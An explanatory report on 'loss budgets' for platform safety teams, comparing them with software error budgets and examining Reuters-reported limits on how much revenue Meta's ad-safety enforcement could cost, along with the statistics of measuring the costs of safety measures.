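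The company still has to decide the budget's size. A share of revenue is easy to calculate, but it doesn't depend on how much harm the products cause. If revenue falls by a fifth, to $1.6 billion, the budget falls to $8 million. The best the team can then do is fund A and B, so it gives up D even if D would still cost $3 million and prevent just as much harm. Responsible-AI work seems to follow the economy even without a formal rule. According to Wang and colleagues, it often grows in good times and shrinks in bad ones. A fixed sum for several years would protect the team better.

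A company could also base the budget on expected fines, which executives take seriously. Measures that cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion fine from 5% to 2% are worth $30 million a year in expected fines alone. But a company that spends only up to its expected fines isn't giving anything up, because a company that cared only about profit would do the same. Such a budget would also provide no money for harms that no regulator punishes.

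Basing the budget on estimated harm best fits its purpose. The company decides what it would pay to avoid one harm, say $150, and sets the budget high enough to fund every measure that costs less than that per harm avoided. In the example, this gives exactly $10 million. But somebody has to choose the $150 figure and defend it. The method also requires honest cost estimates before the company sets the budget, when the team has a reason to make its list of worthwhile measures look as long as possible.

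### What software reliability offers as a model

Companies already run similar budgets for software failures. Site reliability engineers keep a company's services working, and Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on their methods, describes a conflict much like the one between safety and product teams. Companies judge product developers on how quickly they release new code and reliability engineers on how rarely the service fails. Because new code often causes failures, reliability engineers want fewer releases than developers do. The two sides usually settle on an informal balance, which may only reflect who negotiates better.

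An error budget replaces this negotiation with a number. Product managers set a target for the quarter, such as answering 99.9% of requests successfully. The other 0.1% is the error budget. A monitoring system counts the failures, and developers can keep releasing code as long as some budget is left. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016) converts such targets into allowed downtime. A service with 99.9% availability can be down for 43.2 minutes in a 30-day month, so a 20-minute outage would use almost half of that.

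This allowance belongs to the product team. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* suggests that the team should ideally use all of it on the risks of launching new features quickly. An error budget is more like a harm limit than a loss budget, because it lets the product team do a certain amount of damage, while a loss budget lets the safety team lose a certain amount of revenue.

As a result, the two kinds of budget have opposite effects when they run out. A product team that uses up its error budget has to stop releasing features, which makes the service safer. When a safety team uses up its loss budget, it has to stop launching measures that cost money, so the company becomes less able to respond to new harms, possibly in the middle of a crisis. A company with a loss budget therefore needs an emergency reserve, or a rule that lets the team overspend and repay the money later.

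*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out detailed rules for an invented online game. If the game has exceeded its error budget over the previous four weeks, the team halts all releases except security fixes and repairs for the most urgent bugs. During the freeze, the team must work on reliability if its own code caused the failures, but it may continue developing features if a company-wide network problem caused them. Any incident that uses more than 20% of the four-week budget requires a formal review, and the chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation. A loss budget would need similar rules about which losses count and who settles disputes, although a chief technology officer who is also responsible for growth would be a poor choice to settle them.

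Google Cloud (2018) describes a freeze as a last resort after a series of bad releases. Teams can also slow releases as the budget gets low. According to Google, developers will often ask for more testing at that point, because they don't want to delay their own launches. This depends on the reliability team having the authority to stop launches if the service misses its target, so an error budget needs something like a release veto.

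It also helps that reliability failures cost companies money. Google gives the example of a service with $1 million in revenue that could raise its availability from 99.9% to 99.99%. If all requests are equally valuable, the improvement is worth $900, so the company should pay for it only if it costs less than that. GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* explains that the company's contracts with customers cover availability, and that missing a target may damage its finances and reputation. A user who sees a self-harm video usually has no such contract, and may stay on the site longer. Product managers therefore have a commercial reason to set a sensible reliability target, but may have none to set a strict harm limit. Google also allows a team that is having trouble launching features to loosen its reliability target, and a feed team with the same freedom over a harm limit would probably use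 it.

The error budget also has a ceiling problem. Google treats a reliability target as both a minimum and a maximum, because extra reliability takes time away from new features and users often don't notice it. That approach would be hard to defend for harm, because the people harmed would notice. If a feed caused 60,000 harms under a limit of 76,000, the company could still make risky launches that caused another 16,000.

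### Harms that don't belong in a budget

Many people will object that a budget puts a price on harms that a company should simply forbid. The worked example counts all harms equally, so a user who sees spam counts as much as a child who receives messages from a predator. If spam is cheaper to remove, the team will spend its budget on removing spam. The company could count one predatory message as 1,000 spam posts, but it would still tolerate some predatory messages whenever preventing them cost too much.

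Google's engineers deal with a similar problem by treating some failures separately. If a contacts app sometimes fails to show profile pictures, they try to fix it quickly. If the app shows one user's private contacts to another, they consider it appropriate to take the whole service down. Google has also kept the requirement that search ads shouldn't slow down the search through every generation of its ads system.

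A company can likewise forbid certain harms outright and use the budget for the rest, but it then has to pay for preventing the forbidden harms separately. Suppose removing illegal content costs $4 million a quarter and the company takes this from the safety team's $10 million budget. With the remaining $6 million, the team can at best fund A and D, which prevent 64,000 harms instead of 124,000.

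This answers the objection for harms that the company can identify in advance and is willing to prevent at almost any cost. For other harms, the company can't really avoid setting a price. A company that refuses to put a figure on harm but rejects C as too expensive has still decided that avoiding each of those harms isn't worth $200.

Adding up harms also hides who suffers them. Suppose a company has 100 hours of moderators' time to divide between two languages. Each hour prevents 10 harms in the more widely spoken language or 5 in the other. The company prevents the most harms by spending all 100 hours on the more widely spoken language, where it prevents 1,000, and none in the other. If it wants to prevent equally many in both, it spends about 33 hours on the more widely spoken language and 67 on the other, preventing about 333 harms in each, or 667 in total.

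*The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) defines the price of fairness, a measure of this kind of loss, as (S − F)/S, where S is the largest total benefit possible and F is the total under a fair division. For the two languages, the price is (1,000 − 667)/1,000, or about 33%. That division follows max-min fairness, which makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. The paper also covers proportional fairness, under which switching to any other division would cause percentage losses that add up to at least as much as the percentage gains. Here, it gives each language 50 hours and prevents 750 harms, so its price is 25%.

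Ignoring fairness also causes losses. *Access Management in Joint Sensing and Communication Systems* (2021), a paper about sharing radio bandwidth, calculates a "price of efficiency", which is how much the worst-off party loses when the total takes priority. In the moderation example, the price of efficiency is 100%, because speakers of the smaller language get no help.

This research doesn't give companies a standard figure for a budget. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) improves the original estimates of how large the loss from fairness can be, including for cases where some parties could gain more than others. According to *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026), the worst-case loss may approach the entire total as the number of parties grows. But it also describes earlier work on randomly generated cases where a max-min fair division came close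 to the best possible total. Because the loss can vary this much, a company has to estimate it for its own product.

### How much evidence there is from practice

There is very little public evidence that companies have given safety teams a loss budget to spend freely. Walk proposed the idea but named no company that had tried it. Cunningham and colleagues describe how platforms set goals and ranking weights, but don't mention an amount of revenue that a safety team may give up. The time-boxes in Wang and colleagues' interviews fixed a delay in advance, not a loss of revenue. The case for loss budgets therefore rests mostly on theory and on the comparison with error budgets, which the product team spends.

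Guidance for companies tends to recommend tolerances instead. *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends setting limits on metrics that trade off against each other. For example, a company might accept a limited loss of accuracy in a model to meet a privacy requirement. The guidance also recommends recording the thresholds and the reasons for them, which would help a safety team challenge a decision later. But each tolerance applies to a particular release, and the team can't carry any unused tolerance over to another product.

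Executives may have reasons to avoid naming a sum. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees said that some don't want to set a precedent that others will hold them to, and that companies fear even weak lawsuits because the other side may obtain embarrassing documents. A memo that caps the cost of preventing harm at $10 million and lists the measures the company turned down would be such a document. The best-known figure, Meta's 0.15% of revenue, seems to have been a limit on what its ad-safety team could cost the company, not an amount the team had a right to lose.

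## What happened when Meta limited the revenue its ad-safety team could cost?

In the first half of 2025, Meta barred the team that vets suspicious advertisers from taking actions that could cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue. Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*, published that November, attributes this limit to an internal document from February. "Let's be cautious," the manager in charge wrote. "We have specific revenue guardrails." Meta's revenue for the half-year was $90 billion, so the limit came to about $135 million.

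Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said the documents gave "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". The documents date from 2021 to 2025 and come from Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions. Reuters published two more investigations based on them in December 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes later honoured the series by Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham.

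According to the manager's note, the limit counted revenue lost by blocking scam ads as well as "benign" ads that the team blocked by mistake. Meta has a good reason to count the mistakes, since a wrongly banned shop may lose most of its customers. But counting scam ads means that the team uses up its allowance when it removes the ads it is supposed to remove.

### When Meta bans an advertiser

Meta bans an advertiser only if its automated systems estimate at least a 95% chance that the advertiser is committing fraud. If Meta's only options are to ban the advertiser or do nothing, this threshold makes sense if banning an honest advertiser does about 19 times as much harm as leaving a fraudster on the platform. This is because, at 95%, the advertiser is 19 times as likely to be a fraudster as to be honest.

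At this threshold, what the limit counts also makes a large difference. If exactly 5% of the revenue from banned advertisers were legitimate, a $135 million limit on revenue lost by mistake would let the team remove $2.7 billion of ads. If the limit counted all lost revenue, the team could remove only $135 million of ads, assuming Meta lost all the revenue from each blocked ad. With an 80% threshold, up to a fifth of the revenue might be legitimate, and a limit on mistakes would still let the team remove at least $675 million of ads.

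Other rules were lenient too. According to a 2024 document, staff had to flag a small advertiser for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it. Some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without Meta shutting them down.

Meta charges likely scammers below the 95% threshold more for ads through "penalty bids", which make it harder for them to win the auction for ad space. If Meta counted a suspect's bid at 70% of its value, a $10 bid for a thousand views would count as $7 and lose to a shoe shop's $8 bid. A suspect willing to pay $12 could still win, but would have to bid more than $11.43 instead of just over $8.

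Penalty bids therefore reduce the number of scam ads, but Meta earns more from each one that remains. With an internal price, the company gives up money to avoid harm, whereas a penalty bid makes the suspected advertiser pay Meta more. A team with a limit on lost revenue can afford a penalty much more easily than a ban. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests after the launch showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall.

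Charging advertisers more for breaking the rules does not protect the people who still see their ads. Meta found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules against deceptive practices. Meta kept the company as a customer and charged it more, though it told Reuters that it later cut ties.

### How small was the limit?

Meta's staff estimated in late 2024 that ads for scams, illegal gambling and other banned products would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. According to a November 2024 document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam ads that "present higher legal risk", such as those that falsely claim to come from a well-known brand or person. The $135 million limit is just under 4% of that $3.5 billion.

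Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said Meta later found that it included many legitimate ads and that the true share was lower, but he declined to give a new figure. He may well be right, but even if the true share was half as high, the limit would still be only about 3% of the revenue from banned ads.

A bigger weakness of the comparison with the $3.5 billion is that the figures come from different documents and may not measure the same thing. When Meta blocks a scam ad, it can sell the space to the next bidder. If the scammer would have paid $10 and the next bidder pays $9, Meta loses only $1. At that rate, the team could block $1.35 billion of scam ads, nearly 40% of the $3.5 billion, before costing Meta $135 million. Reuters doesn't report whether Meta counted the full revenue from a blocked ad or only the net loss.

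Meta's targets suggest that it expected to recover much of the lost revenue. After a meeting with Mark Zuckerberg in October 2024, executives aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026, and 5.8% in 2027. The first cut equals 2.8% of revenue, or about $2.5 billion on half-year revenue of $90 billion, which is nearly 19 times the limit. Meta could have met both the target and the limit if other ads filled the space or other teams did part of the work. Otherwise, the ad-safety team couldn't have reached the target without exceeding its limit.

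The targets were part of a plan to focus on countries where Meta feared regulators would act soon. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion. According to the November 2024 document, the $3.5 billion from riskier scam ads almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads", and leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone said this was not the company's policy. He also pointed to investor disclosures in which Meta warns that its work against illicit ads reduces revenue and that the future effect could be material.

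Meta's other defence is that scams have fallen. In November 2025, Stone said user reports of scam ads had dropped by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far that year. The drop in reports is better evidence than the number of removals, which can also rise because there are more scams to remove. But reports may also drop because users stop making them when Meta doesn't act. In 2023, safety staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of the roughly 100,000 valid reports that users made each week about fraudsters messaging them. That estimate covers messages rather than ads, so it doesn't refute Stone's figure.

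### The China team

Before the 0.15% limit, one enforcement team had already shown how much it could do. China blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad, and these ads earned Meta $18.4 billion in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of this money came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content, according to a Reuters investigation that was part of a Pulitzer Prize-winning series.

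Meta set up a special anti-fraud team, and the share fell from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. Half a year's revenue from China was about $9.2 billion, so a drop of ten percentage points is worth roughly $920 million per half-year, before counting any replacement ads. That is almost seven times the limit Meta set for its ad-safety team a few months later.

Meta then stopped the work. A late 2024 document attributes the request to pause it to an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team, lifted a freeze on approving new Chinese ad agencies, and shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests. By mid-2025, banned ads were back to about 16% of revenue from China.

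Reuters couldn't find out exactly what Zuckerberg had asked for. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg hadn't ordered Meta to disband it, but had told teams to "redouble efforts" against scams and other high-risk harms everywhere, including in China. Even by Stone's account, Meta didn't have to keep the 9% it had achieved. In February 2025, managers decided not to seek "parity" between Chinese ads and those from the rest of the world, and aimed only to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone said they did this to focus on the most serious harms worldwide.

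Meta did reverse one decision when the results were bad enough. After it lifted its freeze on approving new Chinese agencies, those agencies brought in advertising worth $240 million a year, half of which broke Meta's safety rules. Meta froze new approvals again in late 2024.

The existing agencies, 11 large firms that sell most of Meta's Chinese ads, had a different protection. When Meta's automated systems flag an ad from one of them, the ad keeps running until a human reviews it, which can take days or never happen. This protects honest advertisers from mistakes, but it puts the burden of proof on the reviewers. One employee wrote that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

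In May 2025, staff found that 800 advertising accounts had run $28 million of banned ads in a month, and that more than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts with this kind of protection. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing only the worst accounts, which ran $2.8 million of harmful ads a month. Safety staff first wanted to check that colleagues working on ad growth wouldn't object. Stone said these numbers weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

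### A budget or a cap?

The 0.15% limit looks a lot like the loss budget that Walk proposed, since it specifies an amount, a period and a team. It may have given the team more freedom than Stepanov had with the news feed, where any "material tradeoff" with engagement was enough to stop a launch. A team that is allowed to lose $135 million can at least argue that a ban that would cost $5 million is affordable.

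The case from May 2025 suggests that the team couldn't give up revenue within its limit without asking first. Even if Meta had lost the full $2.8 million a month, closing those accounts would have cost $16.8 million over six months, or about an eighth of the limit, so a team free to use that limit could have closed them. The staff who checked with their colleagues may have belonged to a different team from the one with the limit, and they may have asked only out of politeness. Still, if Meta had given its safety staff authority over such losses, it would probably have described the decision differently.

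Stone's account suggests that the 0.15% may instead have started as a forecast, since a finance department has to estimate how much revenue enforcement will cost. If the team expected to lose more, finance could have updated the number. This would fit with Meta's removal in 2025 of four fraudulent ad campaigns that had brought in $67 million a month. If Meta lost all of that revenue, those removals alone would have used up the half-year's limit in about two months. But Meta may have removed the campaigns after June, or replaced most of the money with other ads, and in either case the removals wouldn't show that the limit was flexible.

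The manager's note counts against Stone's reading, because a forecast doesn't require anyone to be cautious. A forecast can also become a cap if a manager tells staff to stay below it. Reuters doesn't describe any ban that the team dropped because it had reached 0.15%, so it's hard to know how much the limit affected the team's work. But the evidence fits a cap better than a grant of authority, because the documents show Meta restricting how much revenue the team could cost, and none of the reported passages gives the team a right to the full $135 million.

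### The playbook on advertiser verification

The largest measure Meta considered, universal verification, was far too costly for the team to adopt under its revenue limit. It would require every advertiser to prove its identity before buying ads. Without it, a banned fraudster can open a new account under another name. Meta's staff thought that verification would reduce scams and that the company could introduce it in any country in less than six weeks.

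Meta estimated that universal advertiser verification would cost about $2 billion to introduce and up to 4.8% of total revenue in lost advertising. The upper figure is 32 times the 0.15% limit. Google had announced universal verification in 2020 and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers. Meta chose to accept universal verification only where the law required it, an approach labeled "reactive only" in its documents.

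Reuters reported on 31 December 2025 that Meta staff had written a "playbook" for delaying such laws. Under the playbook, Meta would promise a voluntary scheme a year before a country was likely to regulate, and ask for time to let it work. After six months, it would require verification from "new and risky" advertisers to gain more time. If the government still made verification compulsory for all advertisers, Meta would keep asking for an extension.

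The playbook also included a method from Japan, where officials searched Meta's public library of ads to see how many scams they could find. Staff worked out which search terms people there used, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. This made scams rarer in those search results than on the platform as a whole. Stone said this was not misleading because Meta had also removed the ads from its platforms. He denied that Meta tried to stall regulation and said verification was "not a silver bullet". He also said 70% of Meta's revenue came from advertisers it considered verified.

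In 2024, Taiwan's regulators demanded verification of all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, so Meta rushed to comply before the deadline. Taiwan's digital ministry said that stricter rules had cut investment scam ads by 96% over the past year. Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore found an immediate reduction in scam ads of up to 29%. The ministry's figure covers a longer period and only investment scams, and Taiwan had also started scanning Meta's ads with its own AI system.

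The experiment also showed a problem with protecting one country at a time. Many scammers aim the same ad at several countries, so when Meta blocked an ad in Taiwan, its system showed the ad more often elsewhere. This recovered much of the lost revenue, but staff noted that it also moved the harm. If Meta had measured only scams in Taiwan and its own total revenue, it would have seen fewer scams at a low cost and missed the increase in scams shown to people in other countries.

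Meta considered voluntarily verifying all advertisers. In November 2024, staff saw a chance to set the timetable and definitions before governments did, and they planned to announce the change in the first half of 2025. Meta postponed the announcement and then cancelled it. Leadership had changed its mind, according to one document, which gives no reason.

### Investigations and lawsuits since the reports

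After the first Reuters article, two US senators asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Meta. According to Meta's internal documents, the SEC was already examining the company's ads for financial scams. The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, citing the reporting. Meta said it strongly disagreed with the allegations.

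In October 2026 Rhode Island became the first US state to sue over scam ads, after a similar case by Santa Clara County, California. The state accuses Meta of helping advertisers create and target fraudulent ads while assuring the public that it worked hard to stop them (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). It wants financial penalties and a court order. The state's announcement relies on Reuters for several of the main figures, so the lawsuit doesn't independently confirm them.

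Private lawsuits have had less success. MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026) reports that a federal judge threw out a case about ads created by fraudsters. Another judge dismissed a proposed class action over investment scams because federal securities law barred the state claims, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*. Meta has also invoked Section 230, a US law that protects websites from many claims over content other people provide, in a case over investment ads that used the faces of real financial advisers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*).

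The courts haven't settled how far that protection extends. The Consumer Federation of America argues that Section 230 doesn't give Meta "sweeping immunity", according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). Kitson's *Meta sued over crypto fraud* (2026) reports that three users who say they lost money to cryptocurrency scams have taken a similar approach to Rhode Island's, alleging that Meta actively helped to create, place and target the ads. If courts accept that argument, Meta's ad tools could become a legal risk as well as a source of revenue.

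Meta may also be moving towards wider verification. Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026) reports a goal of verifying 90% of advertisers. Sezen Yeşil, Meta's policy director for Turkey and Azerbaijan, said in November 2026 that half were already verified. Her figures may cover only her region, and they are shares of advertisers, so they aren't comparable with Stone's 70% figure, which is a share of revenue.

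The greatest financial pressure now comes from Europe. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced preliminary findings that Meta had neither properly assessed the risk of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram nor taken effective measures against it. The Commission named advertiser verification as one possible remedy. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam ads and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams in the past year.

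Meta can still respond before the Commission makes a final decision. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual revenue. Meta's revenue was more than $200 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine would be more than $12 billion, compared with the $1 billion in fines that Meta had expected.

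## How is the cost of a safety measure measured, and does it last?

A loss budget depends on estimates of what each safety measure costs. Nobody can look up, for example, the revenue that Meta would have earned from an advertiser it banned. If the estimates are twice the true costs, the team can afford only half as many measures.

### How companies estimate a loss

Companies usually measure the cost of a safety measure with a randomised experiment. Platforms typically run these tests for between three days and three months, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms and four universities.

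Ads are harder to test than feeds because advertisers can move their spending. If Meta hides scam ads from half its users, the scammers may spend more to reach the other half, just as they spent more in other countries when Meta blocked their ads in Taiwan. Revenue would then fall in the first group and rise in the second, so comparing the two would exaggerate what Meta would lose by hiding the ads from everyone.

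A holdout can run for months or years, so it shows whether a loss lasts. However, engineers have to keep the old version working, and the people in the holdout remain exposed to the harm. Companies often hold back a bundle of changes and keep adding to it, which makes it hard to tell the effect of any single measure.

A company that can't wait to measure the long-run effect has to forecast it. The simplest forecast uses the effect from the short test, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. More elaborate models predict the long-run effect from early signals such as clicks and return visits. Models that learn from ordinary user data can be badly wrong, because people with more free time both click more today and stay longer. In a 21-month experiment on ad loads at Pandora, a music service, such methods sometimes got even the direction of the effect wrong.

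Short tests usually get the direction of a long-term effect right. Netflix looked at 200 experiments and found that launch decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of cases. The workshop's participants thought published research overstates how often short-term and long-term effects go in opposite directions, because such reversals are more interesting. But they named changes to content quality as one of the main cases where reversals do happen, and many safety measures change content quality.

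The size of an effect in a short test is less reliable. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes around a month to reach half its long-run size. If it grows smoothly at that rate, a test shows just over a quarter of the final effect after two weeks. A 0.3% drop in daily users at that point could eventually become a drop of about 1.1%. So a short test can understate the cost of a safety measure as well as overstate it.

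### Losses that turned into gains

Facebook once gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer quality terms, which push down low-quality posts. Cunningham and colleagues report that after a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures. The terms against clickbait and "ad farms" (sites that exist mainly to show ads) made the biggest difference. After two years, the same group was less active than users with the full formula.

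The one-month figure comes from a leaked Facebook document, and the two-year result comes from a 2023 book by Jeff Horwitz, who later worked on the Reuters series about Meta. The published summaries don't include the size of the later drop or when the gain turned into a loss. The experiment removed several quality terms together, so it can't show that each one was a net benefit on its own.

YouTube saw a similar reversal when it demoted videos that it classified as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. *On YouTube's recommendation system*, published by the company, puts the gain at 0.5% over two and a half months. Neither version gives the number of users or the margin of error, and both come from YouTube, which wants people to believe its recommendations are responsible. Still,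 anyone who judged the change after three weeks would have blamed the safety team for a temporary loss.

Sigerson and colleagues cite two more examples. When Facebook sent users only the most relevant notifications, they spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they spent more than the control group. In another experiment, Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse. Users initially put more effort into refining their searches, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

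A safety measure can also increase use of a platform from the start while worsening the harm it was meant to reduce. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform boosted these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, stopping for each user once one clip had appeared.

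The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Those in the campaign used the app 14.75% more at night and 2.18% more overall. Their total use remained 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign ended, and their night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues think the recommendation system learned from users' reactions what else they would enjoy. After the campaign, the system showed them more videos about games, anime and sports, which celebrity fans also tended to watch. Time spent on live streams, which a different system handles, didn't change. Both findings support their explanation, although they can't rule out that the clips simply worked as advertising.

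The effect is surprisingly large. Only 18% of the campaign group received a clip, compared with 2% of the control group, so a single clip would have to raise night use by about 93% among the people who saw it because of the boost. The analysis also appears to treat each user's days as independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are, though the effects during the campaign are large enough to remain after a correction. The study measured app use, not sleep, and covers one unusual kind of reminder. Such a campaign would use none of the safety team's loss budget, and a company that tracked only the budget would probably call it a success.

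### How many users a test needs

Small losses are hard to detect because users differ so much from one another. If each group has n users and the standard deviation of revenue per user is σ, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(2σ²/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true change of size d at the usual 5% significance level, d has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

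n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/d² ≈ 16σ²/d².

On many services, a few customers bring in much of the revenue. If the standard deviation of revenue per user is five times the mean, detecting a 0.15% change, the size of Meta's limit, takes 16 × (5/0.0015)², or about 178 million users per group.

| Change in revenue per user | Users needed per group |
|---|---|
| 5% | 160,000 |
| 1% | 4 million |
| 0.3% | 44 million |
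| 0.15% | 178 million |
| 0.05% | 1.6 billion |

A company with a million users can put at most 500,000 in each group, so it can reliably detect only changes of about 2.8% or more. Its safety team might launch a measure that costs 2% of revenue without anyone noticing. A holdout would also be too small to reliably show whether the team had caused a 2% drop.

A small company can improve its estimates by comparing users with their own past behaviour, or by measuring something less variable than revenue. On the Chinese video platform, the standard deviation of daily time on the app was only about 1.1 times the mean. At that ratio, detecting a 0.15% change takes about 8 million users per group instead of 178 million. That is still far too many for a small company, so it may have to base its budget on larger changes or rough forecasts.

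Even large companies have trouble estimating the combined cost of many small safety measures. Suppose a safety team launches 30 measures that each cost 0.05% of revenue, for a total of 1.5%. If the company tests each one on 4 million users per group, the standard error of each estimate is about 0.35 percentage points, seven times the true cost. The errors partly cancel, but the sum of the 30 estimates still has a standard error of about 1.9 points, which is larger than the total cost. With a single holdout group that gets none of the 30 measures, the company could estimate the total with a standard error of only 0.35 points.

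The company needs to charge the team's budget for the combined loss measured in a holdout, or for its best estimate of each measure's effect on revenue, including measures that seem to make money. If it charges only for measures with a statistically significant loss, it will miss most of the small costs and overcharge the team for measures that did badly by chance.

### How the accounting period changes the result

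Suppose a company has quarterly revenue of $2 billion and a safety budget of $10 million a quarter. Demoting tabloid-style videos costs it $10 million in the first quarter, then earns an extra $4 million in each of the next three. Under quarterly accounts, the measure uses up the whole first-quarter budget, even though it makes a profit of $2 million over the year.

A product manager with a June target will oppose this measure even if he believes the forecast, because the gains come too late for him. The delay may have been much longer in Facebook's experiment. Over two years, a team with half-yearly goals is judged four times, and the manager who accepted the early loss may have left before the gain appears.

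*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how much the period over which a cost is measured can matter. The platform in the model recommends two items at each visit and can choose between popular items, which everyone likes fairly well, and niche items, which a few people love. Recommending only popular items produces the most engagement. Including a niche item at first loses some engagement but lets the platform find out who would love such items. A discount factor sets how much the platform values engagement at the next visit compared with this one.

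| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in benefit to users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only this visit counts) | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The loss almost disappears because most of it comes at the start, while the platform uses what it learns for a long time. Pinterest seems to have found something similar. In a long-term holdout described in *PinEqualizer* (2026), fresh content's benefits for retention outweighed its short-term losses. Neither example is about safety, though, and measuring over a longer period lowers the average loss only if the loss fades, which it doesn't if a safety measure reduces revenue by 0.3% every quarter for ten years.

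Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, argues that executives would give up substantial numbers of daily users in the short term if they could be shown with confidence that this would bring more in the long term. He thinks companies give teams short-term engagement targets mainly because engagement is easier to measure. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to run holdouts for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let independent auditors check them. A company with a loss budget could also use these results to refund the safety team when a measure's cost disappears, or charge it more when the cost grows.

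### Why harm is harder to measure

Companies record revenue automatically, but someone has to define harm before anyone can count it. Platforms can use software to estimate how many posts break a rule, or ask users whether they have experienced bullying. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes often affect answers to specific questions like this, but typically move broader outcomes, such as well-being or political polarisation, by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months.

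In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who had received its "meaningful social interactions" changes with users who had gone without them for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. If each group had 50,000 people, the survey could reliably detect a change of about 0.018 standard deviations. It could easily have missed a change of 0.01, which might still matter across billions of users. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. For example, diet videos may be harmless to most viewers but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder.

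Detecting a change in a rare harm requires a very large test. Suppose one user in 100,000 loses their savings to a scam each month, and a safety measure would halve that rate. By the same formula, a one-month test would need about 6.4 million users per group to detect the improvement. About 64 people in the control group would lose their savings during the test.

Some of the harm also falls on people outside the experiment. A false post may lead somebody to threaten an election worker who doesn't use the platform at all. A company may therefore have a fairly precise estimate of the revenue it lost and only a vague one of the harm it prevented. One platform at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe found that "a narrow scope works". A company can show that fewer strangers are contacting teenagers, for example, but would find it much harder to show that teenagers are happier.

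### Does safety pay for itself?

YouTube argues that "responsibility is good for business." It says most viewers don't want recommendations for borderline videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and many advertisers refuse to appear beside them. The Facebook and YouTube reversals support this argument for clickbait and tabloid-style videos, which attract clicks but disappoint people.

Cunningham thinks that low-quality content usually drives users away in the long run, but that "sensitive" content, such as nudity, abuse and extreme partisan politics, often keeps them. A platform that reduces sensitive content can therefore lose users permanently. Platforms still reduce it, partly out of moral duty and partly to avoid trouble with advertisers, regulators and the press. He estimates that moderation often makes up around 5% of their total costs, although the effects on retention are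 typically 0.1% or less.

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment outside the companies' control that also found a cost. The researchers recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random group of them, about 7% of posts, comments and replies. Time on Facebook fell by 9.2%, and the number of ads that users saw there fell by 27%. Users spent 22% more time on related websites where the extension hid nothing, so a platform that acts alone may lose some of its users' time to competitors.

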